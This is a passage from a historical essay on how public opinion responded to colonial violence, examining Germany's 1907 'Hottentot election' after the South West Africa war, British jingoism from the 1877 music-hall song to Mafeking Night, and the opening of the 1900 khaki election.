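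The army was not in danger either. Peter Spahn, a leader of the Centre, pointed out that December that 8,000 German soldiers faced 300 armed Nama. Before the end of the month most of the remaining fighters, a group called the Bondelzwarts, had surrendered, and newspapers were reporting that the command expected a quick end to the war. In his speech opening the new Reichstag in 1907 (*Der Kaiser eröffnet den Reichstag (1907)*, German History in Documents and Images), the Kaiser announced that the troops had subdued the hostile tribes except for a few remnants. He said that a considerable reduction of the force would in all likelihood be possible, two months after the Centre had asked for much the same thing.

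The Centre did not oppose the war, and its spokesmen assumed that the army would defeat the last resistance before the troops went home. They objected to the cost and to the idea that parliament should approve whatever the generals asked for. Erzberger's widely read pamphlet on the colonies did not criticise Trotha's policy of annihilation. The Social Democrats were harsher and wrote about the atrocities in their campaign literature. But Bebel had told the Reichstag on 1 December, in a speech quoted in the Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Der Reichstag und die „Hottentottenwahl“ von 1907*, that colonial policy was not in itself a crime and that his party would support it if the colonisers came as friends and teachers. No major party asked voters to punish the men responsible for the deaths in the Omaheke.

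Bertram (1964), in *Die Wahlen zum Deutschen Reichstag vom Jahre 1912*, calls the dispute over nine million marks a second-rate occasion for dissolving the Reichstag and says the dissolution surprised everyone. In his account, Bülow wanted to free the government from its dependence on the Centre, which was increasingly exploiting its position. For that he needed the left liberals, whom he had been courting for months. A member of the royal family had attended the funeral of their leader, Eugen Richter, in March 1906, and a few months later Bülow had invited Richter's successor to his summer residence. Sobich adds a motive that has more to do with the colonies. The government did not want Germans or foreigners to think that Germany's position as a world power was the project of a small minority running the state, and a bargain with the Centre would have given that impression.

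### The campaign

Bülow set out his campaign message in an open letter at New Year to General von Liebert, who ran a league against the Social Democrats. He wrote that the fight was for the honour of the nation against the Social Democrats, the Poles, the Centre Party and the Guelphs (Hanoverians who wanted their old kingdom back). Conservatives, National Liberals and left liberals, who disagreed about most things, met daily in Berlin and agreed to support common candidates wherever the Centre or the Social Democrats threatened a seat. Their alliance became known as the Bülow bloc.

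The left liberals had changed their position the most. For years they had opposed colonies as bad business. After the risings began in 1904, they voted for all the war funds because German lives were at stake and they did not want to be accused of abandoning the soldiers. The Colonial Society, the main colonial lobby, made that accusation against the other opposition parties. Its president, Duke Johann Albrecht of Mecklenburg, claimed that the December vote would have forced Germany's brave warriors to quit the field before "wild, robber Hottentots".

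Bloc campaigners linked this image of Africans to an older image of the revolutionary worker and a newer one of foreign powers closing in on Germany. Walkenhorst notes that Rosa Luxemburg, on the left of the Social Democrats, spoke of an intellectual pogrom atmosphere.

Dernburg toured Germany with a calmer message, telling audiences that the colonies would become profitable once Germany had built railways, invested capital and trained its officials. On 8 January he spoke in Berlin at the invitation of a group of professors, in a hall so full that the organisers had to close the doors. He described the native population as the colonies' most important resource, which Germany had to make productive. He said some natives would be destroyed in the process, as some wild animals were when civilisation arrived, and cited the United States as proof. He thought the Herero valuable enough to help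 back on their feet, but described the Nama as vagrant and dangerous. Nama prisoners were dying on Shark Island at the time. His listeners, who were among the best educated people in Germany, applauded him enthusiastically.

*The Professors' Africa* (Grimmer-Solem 2007) makes the professors' campaign the best documented part of the election. Gustav Schmoller, the most influential economist in Berlin and a friend of Bülow, led the campaign. On 27 December he and his colleagues sent out an invitation to a meeting, with 42 signatures, including those of the painter Max Liebermann and the composer Richard Strauss. The meeting took place on 8 January and founded the Colonial-Political Action Committee. Schmoller told the committee to aim at the three million Germans who had not bothered to vote in 1903. The historian Hans Delbrück said that preparations were complete and only money was missing,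 and the guests gave 2,347 marks that evening.

On 19 January the committee held a dinner in a Berlin hotel, where Bülow gave a major election speech to an audience without journalists, and the newspapers complained. Minna Cauer, a leading campaigner for women's rights, had already complained that the organisers of the 8 January meeting had excluded women. She did not object to the meeting's purpose, but she thought it short-sighted to seek mass support for world power while shutting out women who wanted to work for it.

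The committee printed the speeches of 8 January together with a *Colonial-Political Guide*, a short primer by the historian Gustav Roloff, and gave both away. It sent 114,000 copies to primary school teachers and 300 to each of some 250 chambers of commerce, agriculture and trade. In all it distributed nearly 700,000 copies at a cost of over 27,000 marks, which left it in debt by June. The German Navy League handled part of the distribution and slipped two crude party pamphlets into the teachers' parcels, which the committee had to disown in the press.

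Roloff's guide contained little patriotic rhetoric. He argued that the colonies were a light burden and that railways would civilise Africa, and he played down the mistreatment of Africans by comparing Germany's record with its rivals'. In an appendix he described how English settlers in Virginia had massacred the native population, so that readers could see the recent brutality in South West Africa as a setback common to all successful empires. He was addressing people who already knew about the brutality. Grimmer-Solem summarises the committee's position as saying that massacres were regrettable but an unavoidable part of spreading civilisation.

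It is hard to say how many votes the pamphlets won. Roloff finished the guide just in time for the election, and many of the 700,000 copies went out afterwards. Grimmer-Solem argues that an enormous number of Germans received a moderate-sounding case for empire from people they respected, but he does not claim that the pamphlets swung the result. In February, a schoolmaster near Bochum wrote to Schmoller that every pupil had to read one of the pamphlets before leaving his school.

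### Votes and seats

The official results are in German History in Documents and Images' *Elections to the Reichstag (1890–1912)*. The table groups the parties by their position on the war funding. Votes are in millions, and shares are of all valid votes.

| | 1903 votes | Share | Seats | 1907 votes | Share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 3.011 | 31.7% | 81 | 3.259 | 29.0% | 43 |
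| Centre | 1.875 | 19.7% | 100 | 2.180 | 19.4% | 105 |
| Poles | 0.348 | 3.7% | 16 | 0.454 | 4.0% | 20 |
| **Refused the money** | 5.234 | 55.1% | 197 | 5.893 | 52.4% | 168 |
| Two conservative parties | 1.281 | 13.5% | 75 | 1.532 | 13.6% | 84 |
| National Liberals | 1.313 | 13.8% | 51 | 1.637 | 14.5% | 54 |
| Three left-liberal parties | 0.877 | 9.3% | 36 | 1.234 | 10.9% | 49 |
| **Bülow bloc** | 3.471 | 36.6% | 162 | 4.403 | 39.0% | 187 |

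The parties that refused the money won a majority of the votes in both 1903 and 1907. Their share of the vote fell by 2.7 percentage points, but their share of the Reichstag's 397 seats fell from almost half to 42 per cent. The Social Democrats account for the whole loss of seats. They lost 38 despite gaining about 250,000 votes, while the Centre and the Poles both gained seats.

Two features of the electoral system hurt the Social Democrats, but one of them, the unequal size of constituencies, was an old grievance, so only the other can explain the change since 1903. Big-city constituencies had far more voters than rural ones, but each elected one deputy, so the party's many urban votes won it few seats. In 1907 it received about 76,000 votes for each seat it won, compared with about 21,000 for the Centre. The Deutsches Historisches Museum attributes part of the loss to new constituency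 boundaries, which appears to be a mistake, because the state had kept the old boundaries while the cities grew.

The difference in 1907 was the run-off pacts. Suppose a Social Democrat wins 45 per cent of the vote in a constituency, a National Liberal 30 and a Conservative 25. With no majority, the top two go to a second ballot. If half the Conservatives stay at home, the Social Democrat wins by 45 to about 43. If they all turn out for the National Liberal, the Social Democrat loses by 55 to 45, although no voter's preferences have changed. The bloc's leaders had agreed to bring about the second outcome as often as they could. A comparison with 1898 gives some idea of the effect. The Social Democrats won 56 seats with 27.2 per cent of the vote that year, but 43 with 29.0 per cent in 1907. The small antisemitic parties, which generally sided with the bloc, went from 11 seats to 22 on an almost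 unchanged vote. Bülow needed them because his three main groups were 12 seats short of a majority.

Turnout rose from 76.1 per cent in 1903 to 84.7 per cent in 1907. Schmoller was right that there had been three million non-voters, and by 1907 there were only about two million, although the electorate had grown by 800,000. The parties together received some 1.77 million more valid votes than in 1903. The bloc gained about 930,000 of these, a little over half, while the parties that had refused the money gained about 660,000. Ballots were secret and some men must have switched sides, so these figures can't show how the former non-voters voted. Still, the bloc's share of the increase was much larger than its earlier share of the vote, as one would expect if the patriotic campaign had reached people who did not usually vote.

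Some seat counts differ from the official table. Lahmann reports that the Centre and the Social Democrats fell from 216 seats to 168, but the table gives them 181 before the election and 148 after. His second figure matches the table only if it includes the Poles. His first comes close only if it also includes the Guelphs, the Danes and the deputies from Alsace-Lorraine. He seems to have compared a broad opposition in 1903 with a narrower one in 1907, which turns a loss of 29 seats into one of 48. He gives the bloc 216 seats in the new Reichstag, while the table gives it 209 if the antisemites count as members. The difference is probably a few independents. Walkenhorst has the Social Democrats losing 37 of 80 seats, perhaps because he starts from the number they held just before the dissolution.

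### Freiburg

Weitzel's study of Freiburg, a mostly Catholic city in Baden, describes a local campaign about the colonies. The leading newspaper was National Liberal and reported on the colonies constantly and favourably, so if colonial enthusiasm could sway votes anywhere, it should have had a fair chance there.

On 28 December Constantin Fehrenbach, a Centre politician and later chancellor, gave a lecture on South West Africa to about 2,000 people. He covered the geography, the origins of the revolt, the troop numbers and the budget. He said the war had decimated the Africans, whom the colony needed to work the land, and he praised the missionaries for restoring the imprisoned Herero to decent nourishment. Horrified letters from missionaries had already given Germans a very different picture of the army's camps.

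Ernst Fabricius, a professor of ancient history, answered for the liberals the next evening. He blamed the Centre for delaying the southern railway, so that sick soldiers still had to travel by ox-cart in terrible pain. The Centre had asked to see proper plans for the line, and Fabricius asked whether a railway in South West Africa was a tram to Günterstal, on the edge of Freiburg. The two men went on arguing in print for another fortnight about troop numbers, the railway and who had misquoted whom.

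The liberal candidate, Rudolf Obkircher, spent more effort attacking the political power of the Catholic Church than defending the colony. Speakers at a Social Democratic rally called the colonial question rather a side issue and talked about the price of food. Erzberger, who came to speak for the Centre, declared that care for the natives should be at the heart of colonial policy, but every scandal he then listed was financial. Weitzel finds that all the parties accepted colonialism in principle and complained about its cost.

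In the first ballot the Centre's candidate, the master baker Carl Hauser, won 13,495 votes, Obkircher 10,519 and the Social Democrat Ernst Kräuter 6,282. The Social Democratic leadership in Baden told its voters to abstain in the run-off on 5 February, which Hauser won by 15,591 votes to Obkircher's 12,486. Weitzel calculates that, if everyone else voted as before, 35 per cent of Kräuter's voters abstained, 31 per cent went to Obkircher and 33 per cent to Hauser. Kräuter's voters evidently did not see the run-off as a choice for or against colonial war.

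The Centre kept Freiburg in 1907, as it had against a National Liberal in 1903, despite weeks of speeches about honour and sacrifice in Africa. It also kept all its other seats in Baden, and the Social Democrats kept their three. One constituency proves little about the rest of Germany, especially since the bloc made its gains elsewhere, at the Social Democrats' expense.

### A reward for the war, or a victory made afterwards

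Lahmann thinks the results "established beyond doubt" that the appeal to patriotism had succeeded, and Guilford reads them as showing a clear preference for empire. Grimmer-Solem calls the election a national referendum on the colonies. On this reading, German voters rewarded a government that had just fought a war of extermination.

Sobich rejects the view that the election was a defeat for socialism and an endorsement of world policy. In the introduction to his book, which the publisher Campus has put online, he calls the defeat of the Social Democrats a myth, and he titles the chapter on the aftermath "Imaginary victory of world policy and taming of the opposition". He notes that most voters had chosen the Centre, the Social Democrats or one of the national minorities. The middle-class press and parties nevertheless managed to present the outcome as a victory for world policy over socialism,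 and in time the losers came to believe it.

Sobich is right about the arithmetic but goes too far in calling the Social Democrats' defeat a myth. Their share of the vote fell in 1907 but rose at all the other elections between 1890 and 1912. Parties campaigning on national honour did better than they had four years earlier, and many more people voted. This was a modest swing in the direction Bülow wanted.

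The majority that voted against the bloc was not a majority against the war either. Bertram thinks the Centre kept its support by reminding voters of the Kulturkampf, Bismarck's campaign against the Catholic Church in the 1870s. Polish candidates did well in Upper Silesia mainly because of Prussian policy against the Polish language. Many of the bloc's voters presumably cared more about opposing the Catholic clergy or the socialists than about the war in South West Africa.

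The election is therefore good evidence of approval among a large minority of voters. About four in ten backed parties that made the war a matter of national honour, at a time when the public knew how Germany was fighting it and the professors' pamphlets were excusing its methods. Some of the other voters acquiesced, and some, mostly Social Democrats, objected. There is little sign of pressure for more violence. Dernburg was telling voters that Germany should preserve the Africans in order to employ them, and the loudest demand for force was to keep troops in a colony where they had almost no one left to fight.

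The result came too late to encourage the killing of 1904, but politicians learned from it how such a war would affect them at the polls. They concluded that voters would forgive an atrocity more readily than a refusal to pay the soldiers. The seat totals supported this conclusion more than the vote totals did, but seats mattered more to politicians.

### What the new majority did

The new Reichstag passed most of the rejected colonial bills without amendment, including the funding for the troops. Dernburg became head of a separate Colonial Office in May 1907, and the southern railway reached Keetmanshoop in June 1908. The troop funding can't have made much difference, because little fighting was left.

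Other changes mattered more to the Africans who had survived. Lahmann's *The Influence of the Colonial Office and Reichstag in German East Africa* describes how Friedrich von Lindequist, who took over from Trotha as governor in November 1905, planned to expropriate Africans, ban them from raising cattle and impose strict labour laws. By Lahmann's account, the old Reichstag majority blocked these plans until it lost the election. In the autumn of 1907 the government authorised regulations that let the colony take the land of anyone who had fought. Africans could not own or lease land without the governor's approval, and no more than ten families could live in one place. All Africans had to carry a pass, and any European could arrest those without one.

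Lahmann may overstate the election's effect. Weitzel, again following Sobich, dates the policy of surveillance, expropriation and forced labour to Lindequist's arrival, more than a year before the vote. The election probably made it easier to put this existing policy into law.

The election's effect on the settlers' power is clearer. In 1908 the Reichstag passed a law that gave the settlers of South West Africa an elected majority on a territorial council with full authority over African labour. In German East Africa the governor, Albrecht von Rechenberg, wanted an economy of African peasants selling their own crops, along with protected labour contracts and limits on flogging. The Reichstag voted him a railway loan in 1908. But the settlers petitioned, formed a league and found allies among the bloc parties, and over the next few years the deputies forced one concession after another. After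 visiting the colony in 1907, Dernburg drafted a law to abolish corporal punishment. He never presented it, and in 1908 he refused even to restrict the practice, because of opposition in the Reichstag.

Much as Mill had predicted, an official on the spot tried to restrain the settlers and was overruled by the elected parliament at home, where the settlers had friends and the Africans did not. Before 1907, that parliament had been the main place where Germans exposed colonial abuses. Its members were probably responding more to organised settlers than to ordinary voters, few of whom can have had views on labour contracts in East Africa. But deputies who had once sought votes by attacking colonial brutality no longer saw much to gain from doing so.

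### The opposition after its defeat

The Centre lost nothing at the polls, but it changed its behaviour more than any other party. Lahmann finds that it resolved never again to be "on the wrong side of any question in which patriotism was involved", and it then voted consistently for colonial legislation. Bloc speakers had spent six weeks calling its leaders disloyal, a dangerous accusation for Catholics, whom Bismarck had treated as enemies of the state within living memory. The left liberals, who had also criticised colonial policy in the past, had already joined the government's majority.

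The Social Democrats then began to argue among themselves. In the spring of 1907 their deputy Gustav Noske assured the Reichstag that socialists would defend Germany against attack as resolutely as anyone else. At the congress of the Socialist International in Stuttgart that August, leading German delegates supported a resolution that left room for a socialist colonial policy, but the congress narrowly rejected it. The party argued over both matters again at its own conference in Essen. Sobich sees these disputes as the start of the party's taming, and the Deutsches Historisches Museum links the insults of 1907 to the party's vote for war credits in August 1914.

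The connection is plausible, but seven years is a long time, and Germans in 1914 had much more immediate reasons to fear looking unpatriotic. The party's views on colonies had also begun to shift before the campaign. Two weeks before the dissolution, Bebel had said that colonisation could be a good deed.

Voters moved on quickly. The bloc broke up in 1909 when the Conservatives, the party of the landowners, joined the Centre to vote down an inheritance tax, and Bülow resigned. The taxes that replaced it fell mainly on ordinary consumers, and a hot, dry summer in 1911 pushed food prices up further. In January 1912 the Social Democrats won 4.25 million votes (34.8 per cent) and 110 seats, which made them the largest party in the Reichstag. Turnout was slightly higher than in 1907, so the men who had come out for the nation's honour had not simply stopped voting. Even in Freiburg, a left liberal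 took the seat from Carl Hauser in the run-off.

None of this revived the old opposition to the colonies. Lahmann finds that the Reichstag remained strongly pro-colonial until 1918. In 1911 it pushed through a law requiring its consent before the government could acquire or give up colonial territory, because deputies were angry about a treaty with France over Morocco and Central Africa in which they thought the government had given too much away.

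## Jingoism: from a song of 1877 to the Mafeking crowds of 1900

Germany's voters left totals that historians can debate, but British enthusiasm for empire is remembered mostly through its crowds, such as the one that stoned William Gladstone's windows in 1878 and the one that filled the West End of London in May 1900 after the relief of Mafeking. Contemporaries called this enthusiasm jingoism. Historians have disagreed for half a century about who the jingoes were and how many there were.

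### The song and the first jingoes

"By jingo" was an old, mild oath. In April 1877 Russia went to war with Turkey, and Benjamin Disraeli's Conservative government feared that the Russians would take Constantinople and gain access to the Mediterranean. Within weeks G. H. MacDermott, a star of the London music halls, was singing G. W. Hunt's song with the chorus "We don't want to fight, but by jingo if we do". In the next lines he boasted of Britain's ships, men and money and promised to keep the Russians out of Constantinople. Word Histories' *origin and meanings of ‘jingo’* (2017) traces the song, usually associated with the crisis of 1878, to May 1877, when a theatrical paper described MacDermott rousing his audience with it. According to The Victorian Web, it was familiar enough by 31 January 1878 for the Liberal MP Sir Wilfrid Lawson to quote it in the Commons to mock a minister's speech.

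Other performers followed with their own war songs. One of them, Charles Williams, was appearing at four halls in April 1878 and advertising "the greatest war-song on record". The halls were businesses, so the songs are decent evidence of what customers liked to hear, but customers could enjoy singing them without wanting a war.

Some of the enthusiasts were violent. In late February 1878 opponents of war with Russia held a Sunday meeting in Hyde Park. The Spectator, a political weekly, estimated that 80,000 to 120,000 people attended, most of them as onlookers. A rough group from the war side rushed the platform, slapped the radical Charles Bradlaugh and threatened to throw another speaker, Auberon Herbert, into the park's lake. Others marched to Gladstone's house in Harley Street, assaulted the police and threw stones at his windows. The war party had some organisation. Its champion, according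 to a report in the Welsh Newspapers archive, was a naval lieutenant called Armit, honorary secretary of the National League, who afterwards wrote to the press about the storming of the platform.

On 13 March George Jacob Holyoake, a secularist and newspaper editor, wrote to the *Daily News* about Armit and "the Jingoes", whom he called a new tribe of music-hall patriots. Word Histories credits Holyoake with the first known use of the name, but World Wide Words' *Jingoism* says that the same paper had used it two days earlier. The journalist George Augustus Sala had used "jingoism" in print by 16 March. In his memoirs of 1893, Holyoake complained that people were applying the word to thoughtful supporters of empire. He had meant the regulars of the racecourse, the taproom and the low music hall, "whose inspiration is beer, whose politics are swagger". The word therefore expressed contempt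 for a class as well as an opinion, and later writers who blamed "jingoes" for a war were often blaming the poor.

The first jingoes wanted Britain to fight Russia in defence of the Ottoman Empire, not over a colony. Ottoman troops had massacred some 12,000 Bulgarians in 1876. Gladstone's Liberals opposed the Ottomans because of that massacre, so most people in the debate must have heard of it. The jingoes supported a war and overlooked an ally's atrocity. Britain did not go to war, because Russia made peace with the Ottomans in March 1878 and that summer a congress in Berlin settled much of what was still in dispute.

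They probably did not speak for the country either. More than 400 delegates from towns and associations met in London in April to oppose war. The Spectator sympathised with them but warned against making too much of the meeting, since the delegates probably represented Liberals, Nonconformists and labourers without votes rather than the whole working class (The Spectator, 13 April 1878). Another 1,500 delegates met in Manchester at the end of the month. Around the same time the Conservatives lost a by-election at Tamworth, which The Spectator called the "utter rout" of the Jingo party.

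For the next twenty years British newspapers mostly used "jingoes" for reckless minorities. Potter finds that they applied the label to French colonial enthusiasts and American expansionists as readily as to Englishmen, and contrasted them with "the people", who supposedly wanted peace. Lord Salisbury was less sure that the people wanted peace, and dreaded having to "run before the jingo hurricane with bare poles", like a ship driven by a storm with no sails set. Britain settled its disputes with the United States over Venezuela in 1895 and with France over Fashoda in 1898 without fighting.

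### The attacks on the war's opponents

Britain went to war in October 1899 with two Boer republics in southern Africa, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State. The Boers, who were descended mainly from Dutch settlers, besieged British garrisons at Ladysmith, Kimberley and Mafeking. In December they won three battles in what the British called Black Week. British troops relieved Kimberley and Ladysmith in February 1900. By then opponents of the war, whom its supporters called pro-Boers, found it dangerous to meet.

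One of the most destructive riots took place in Scarborough in March. Cronwright-Schreiner, a South African who had come to England to give his account of the conflict, was the guest at a reception in a café owned by the Rowntrees, a Quaker family. An MP told the Commons that a crowd, "largely drunk, I believe", had broken every window in the café and in the family's grocery. The riot went on until about two in the morning, when the authorities read the Riot Act and called out soldiers (Hansard's *Motion for Adjournment*). One newspaper estimated the damage at well over £1,000.

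At Margate a mob wrecked the premises of W. J. Powell, a tradesman, on 14 and 15 March. According to an MP's question in Hansard (1900), the chief constable got the crowd to leave by promising to release two men arrested for rioting, and the mayor said publicly that Powell had brought the trouble on himself. In Worksop a crowd reportedly threw stones, eggs and earth at a schoolmaster suspected of pro-Boer opinions, who had been presiding at a temperance meeting. Banbury Museum lists disturbances in eight other places, from Paddington to Peterhead.

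Most of these accounts come from opponents of the war, who had reason to exaggerate the riots. But The Spectator (1900), which by then supported the war, also called the scenes disgraceful and repeated reports that hundreds of people had attacked a meeting at Mile End.

The Liberal leader, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, asked the government on 13 March to find out "how far and by whom" the disturbances were organised. In the debate that followed, members voiced suspicions of a concerted plan but offered no proof. Two days later he said that many of the meetings had been private, and asked when the government's own party had ever been refused a hearing. Members shouted "Aston Riots!" (Hansard), referring to 1884, when Liberals had broken up a Conservative rally near Birmingham. Wrecking opponents' meetings was an old habit in British politics, and some of the rioters in 1900 probably came because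 they wanted a fight.

Still, attacking a man's shop because he opposes a war is a much stronger act of support than cheering a regiment. Although the attackers numbered only in the hundreds in most places, their effect was wider. Mill had hoped for one or two well-informed critics, but Cronwright-Schreiner, who had come from the country where the war was being fought, could not safely attend a reception in a seaside café. The Spectator thought every pro-Boer speech made the majority more determined to continue the war. If so, exposure would have done little to restrain the British public in 1900, even if the police had protected speakers better.

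### Mafeking Night

Mafeking was a small railway town near the Transvaal border, with little strategic value. Colonel Robert Baden-Powell held it through a 217-day siege. News of its relief reached London on the evening of Friday 18 May 1900, and thousands of people danced, drank and kissed strangers in the streets. Liverpool, Newcastle, Birmingham, York and Glasgow celebrated with fireworks, brass bands and factory sirens, and festivities in London continued through Saturday.

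Krebs, in *Gender, Race, and the Writing of Empire*, argues that the newspapers had prepared this outburst for months. A siege suited them because readers could follow it without military knowledge, and it continued like a serial story. The *Daily Mail* had a correspondent inside the town, Lady Sarah Wilson, whom the Boers had captured and exchanged for a prisoner. She described Baden-Powell making the garrison laugh at a Sunday concert and, a few hours later, calmly directing the defence against an expected night attack. The British commander-in-chief, Lord Roberts, had promised relief by 18 May, which gave the public a date to wait for.

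Wemyss Reid, an older journalist who kept a diary of the press for a monthly review, had complained all winter that evening papers were playing on the nerves of "the people". But on Mafeking Night he wrote about "us", and admired a crowd "composed of both sexes and all classes". The writer Rudyard Kipling marvelled at "the nation letting itself go", though according to his wife's diary he had roused their village, Rottingdean, to celebrate. Krebs concludes that the press created a very brief burst of enthusiasm, and that the night is weak evidence about support for empire.

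Spiers, in *Epic sieges*, thinks the feeling was real. He draws on letters home from besieged soldiers and townspeople, printed in local newspapers. Many readers would have known the writers or their families, so they did not depend on the *Daily Mail* for their picture of Mafeking. Spiers argues that after the winter's defeats, people were celebrating ordinary colonists who had refused to surrender. The relief of Kimberley, which Cecil Rhodes had helped to defend along with his diamond mines, produced only muted celebrations, and the *Bristol Mercury* remarked, "At last Mr. Rhodes and his diamonds are safe." That difference is hard to explain if the press could produce a frenzy at will.

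Spiers takes the rejoicing as a sign that the empire was the people's empire, a source of identity and pride. He may well be right about pride, but his own evidence makes Mafeking Night a poor measure of support for the war. The *Manchester Guardian*, which opposed the war, praised the defenders' "endurance, courage, and devotion", and so did the Liberal John Morley. Someone cheering in Piccadilly could have been glad that the town had survived and still not have wanted any Boer farms burned.

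Most of the crowd also knew only part of what had happened in the town. Baden-Powell had fed white and black inhabitants separately and unequally. Krebs draws on the diary of Sol Plaatje, a court translator in Mafeking who later helped found the South African Native National Congress. Plaatje recorded that the food stores were closed to African refugees from February 1900. The refugees had to scavenge until soup kitchens opened in April, and hunger was meant to make them leave through the Boer lines. In his diary, Angus Hamilton of *The Times* criticised Baden-Powell for charging starving people for horsemeat soup. J. Emerson Neilly of the *Pall Mall Gazette*, who defended the policy, described "black spectres and living skeletons" and thought that hundreds had probably died.

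These descriptions come from a diary and books published after the siege. During the siege, Lady Sarah told *Daily Mail* readers that no native need starve if he would walk to the nearest soup kitchen. In his dispatches, Baden-Powell blamed the Boers, who in one incident shot nine African women as they tried to escape at night. A careful newspaper reader could have worked out that Africans were going hungry, but would have read that the Boers or the Africans themselves were to blame. There is therefore little basis for saying that the public approved of the starvation, or even acquiesced in it.

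### Hobson's explanation

J. A. Hobson reported from South Africa for the *Manchester Guardian* in 1899, as war approached. He came home convinced that Rhodes and other mine owners had engineered the conflict to get a Transvaal government that would suit their business. His *Psychology of Jingoism* (1901) tried to explain how this small group had won the support of people who mostly owned no shares in gold mines.

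Hobson's explanation started with the city, where he believed industrial life had crowded people together, worn away their "independence of character", and left them nervous and in need of strong sensations. In the streets and at public gatherings, feelings then spread by suggestion, which he called "quick contagion", so a man in a crowd could pick up a hatred he would never have arrived at alone.

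The crowd needed something to hate, and the popular press supplied it. The *Daily Mail* and its imitators reached people who had never read a daily paper before, and rumours sold more copies than sober reports. Hobson thought that many of the rumours came from the mine owners' newspapers in South Africa, and that this was how the financial interest of a few men had become a popular passion. English men and women wanted to "pierce and tear and hack the bodies" of people whose name they had hardly known a year earlier.

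Hobson's theory directly challenges the restraint hypothesis. He argued that distance leaves people at home with nothing to gain but also keeps them ignorant, so anyone who does have something to gain can easily recruit them. The German rumours of January 1904 about murdered women had a similar effect, whoever started them. In Britain, the future Labour leader Ramsay MacDonald accused the *Daily Mail* of whipping up aggression with lies about the flogging of British women and children. George Rowntree, whose family's café the Scarborough mob had wrecked, was still blaming the newspapers in the 1930s (*The Reminiscences of George Rowntree*).

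Hobson accepted that some people supported the empire from good motives. In a later text, he wrote that a considerable minority sincerely wanted to spread Christianity and reduce cruelty abroad. In his view, their mistake was to think of civilisation as something they could carry to other nations.

The theory has several weaknesses. The rioters of 1878 broke up meetings very like those of 1900, but the *Daily Mail* did not yet exist and no mine owner stood to profit from a war over Constantinople. Newspapers may have made later crowds bigger, but they can't have been necessary. Mine owners were not the only people using the press. Potter notes that the Colonial Secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, and the senior British official in South Africa, Alfred Milner, worked together to win newspaper support for crushing the Transvaal's independence. Potter also traces Hobson's picture of the crowd to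 an older Liberal distrust of mass voting. In 1887 the critic Matthew Arnold called both the new voters and the new journalism "feather-brained".

Hobson also offered little evidence about who was in the crowds. Krebs points out that Hobson assumed the people the press had deluded were workers.

### Clerks, workers and the indifferent

Price (1972), in *An Imperial War and the British Working Class*, challenged that assumption. He found significant opposition to the war in working men's clubs and trade unions. He argued that the enthusiasm for victories and the rush to enlist came from the lower middle class, such as clerks and small shopkeepers, and not from manual workers. He attributed the government's victory in the 1900 election partly to other causes, including a long-term swing away from the Liberals. Krebs similarly calls Mafeking Night a middle-class party with some working-class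 guests.

Most later historians disagree with Price, according to *Re-staging Mafeking in Muswell Hill*, a study of the carnivals that Londoners held in 1900 to raise money for the dependants of dead soldiers. They point to voting, enlistment, charity, popular entertainment and war memorials as evidence that people of all classes supported the war. More than 100,000 volunteers from the part-time and newly raised forces served in South Africa. Two of the new units, the Imperial Yeomanry and the City of London's own volunteers, were largely middle class, which fits Price's argument. But the regular army also took on more than 72,000 men from 1900, most of them workers.

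Some of those 72,000 needed the wages, but the historian Stephen Miller rejects the idea that volunteers joined for purely economic reasons, and stresses patriotism and a wish for adventure. Their enlistment shows that many workers were willing to fight, which refutes the claim that only clerks were. It can't show what other men thought, and the great majority of Britain's several million men of military age stayed at home.

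The London carnivals suggest that support for the soldiers was not confined to clerks. The study gives men's occupations in five of the districts that held carnivals. In the suburb of Hornsey, 25.1 per cent of men and boys aged ten and over had commercial jobs, against 3.5 per cent in the East End, yet both held a carnival. However, the money went to the *Daily Telegraph*'s fund for widows and orphans, which people could support whatever they thought of the war, and organisations that disagreed about the war did take part. Some of those involved also wanted publicity for a business or a party. The most profitable carnival was in St Pancras, which had many business patrons. Nearly all the carnivals that the study examines closely were in areas with Conservative or Liberal Unionist MPs, so it gives less evidence about places where the war was unpopular.

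John MacKenzie started much of the later research by looking beyond the war. He and the historians who followed him found the empire in advertisements, biscuit tins, schoolbooks, theatres and exhibitions, and argued that it had become part of ordinary British life. Their abundant evidence, which covers all classes, establishes that people constantly saw images of the empire, but Krebs objects that seeing the images is not the same as supporting the empire. The novelist Rider Haggard, an advocate of empire, complained for years that the British public took no interest in it. When the war finally interested them, he planned a series of newspaper articles on South Africa but dropped it because readers were sick of the subject.

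Bernard Porter, in *The Absent-Minded Imperialists* (2004), made a similar objection to the whole school. He argued that its members had stretched the word "imperialism" until it meant nothing, and that few people outside the elites took a serious interest in the empire. A year later Andrew Thompson took a position between Porter and the school, arguing that interest varied with the period, the region and the social group. Thompson's view seems the most likely, and it makes any general statement about "the British public" in 1900 suspect.

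Porter's view that the British public rarely thought about the empire counts against the restraint hypothesis, though it may sound like a defence of that public. A public that doesn't care about the colonies won't demand a massacre there, but it won't do much to prevent one either. Policy is left to the minority who do care, many of whom have interests of their own. Price's trade unionists are a little more encouraging, because some of them objected to the war, though their objections didn't stop it.

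The evidence for popular imperialism, from biscuit tins to carnivals, is little help in judging attitudes to violence in particular. The attacks on meetings are the best sign that some people would accept a good deal of violence, since the attackers used it themselves. The language of the time may be another sign. The historian Ian Beckett, whom the carnival study follows, finds that the British wrote about the Boers in dehumanising terms they had previously reserved for people who were not white. Readers used to such language about Africans and Indians would have found it easy to accept about another enemy.

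The public did press the government to use more volunteers than it had intended. Ministers had thought the regular army sufficient and had made few preparations for a large war. According to the carnival study, the government "relented to pressure from below" after Black Week and agreed to use and expand the volunteer forces. Potter is probably right that popular feeling didn't take Britain into the war, but it helped to enlarge the army once the war was going badly. By the end of the war, Britain had sent nearly a quarter of a million men.

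The people who pressed for this wanted more soldiers and, as far as the evidence goes, were not asking for harsher methods. Most of the army's harshest measures came after Mafeking Night. It took Pretoria, the Transvaal's capital, in June 1900, and when the Boers turned to guerrilla war it burned their farms and put their families in camps.

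## The British election of 1900 and the camps in South Africa

By September 1900 British troops held the capitals of both Boer republics, and most people in Britain thought the war was nearly over. The parliament elected in 1895 could have sat until 1902, but Lord Salisbury's government dissolved it on 25 September, and the country voted over the following month. The war went on until May 1902, and most of the civilian deaths came after the election.

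### Why the government did not wait

The government was a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Unionists, who had left the Liberals over self-government for Ireland. Contemporaries called both groups Unionists. According to Sharpe (2000), in *The Liberal Party and the South African War 1899–1902*, the Liberals had gained ground steadily at by-elections until the summer of 1899 and might have hoped to win the next general election narrowly. Once the fighting started, every by-election up to the summer of 1900 showed a swing to the government. Because this advantage might not last, ministers called a general election, which journalists named the "khaki election" after the colour of army uniforms.

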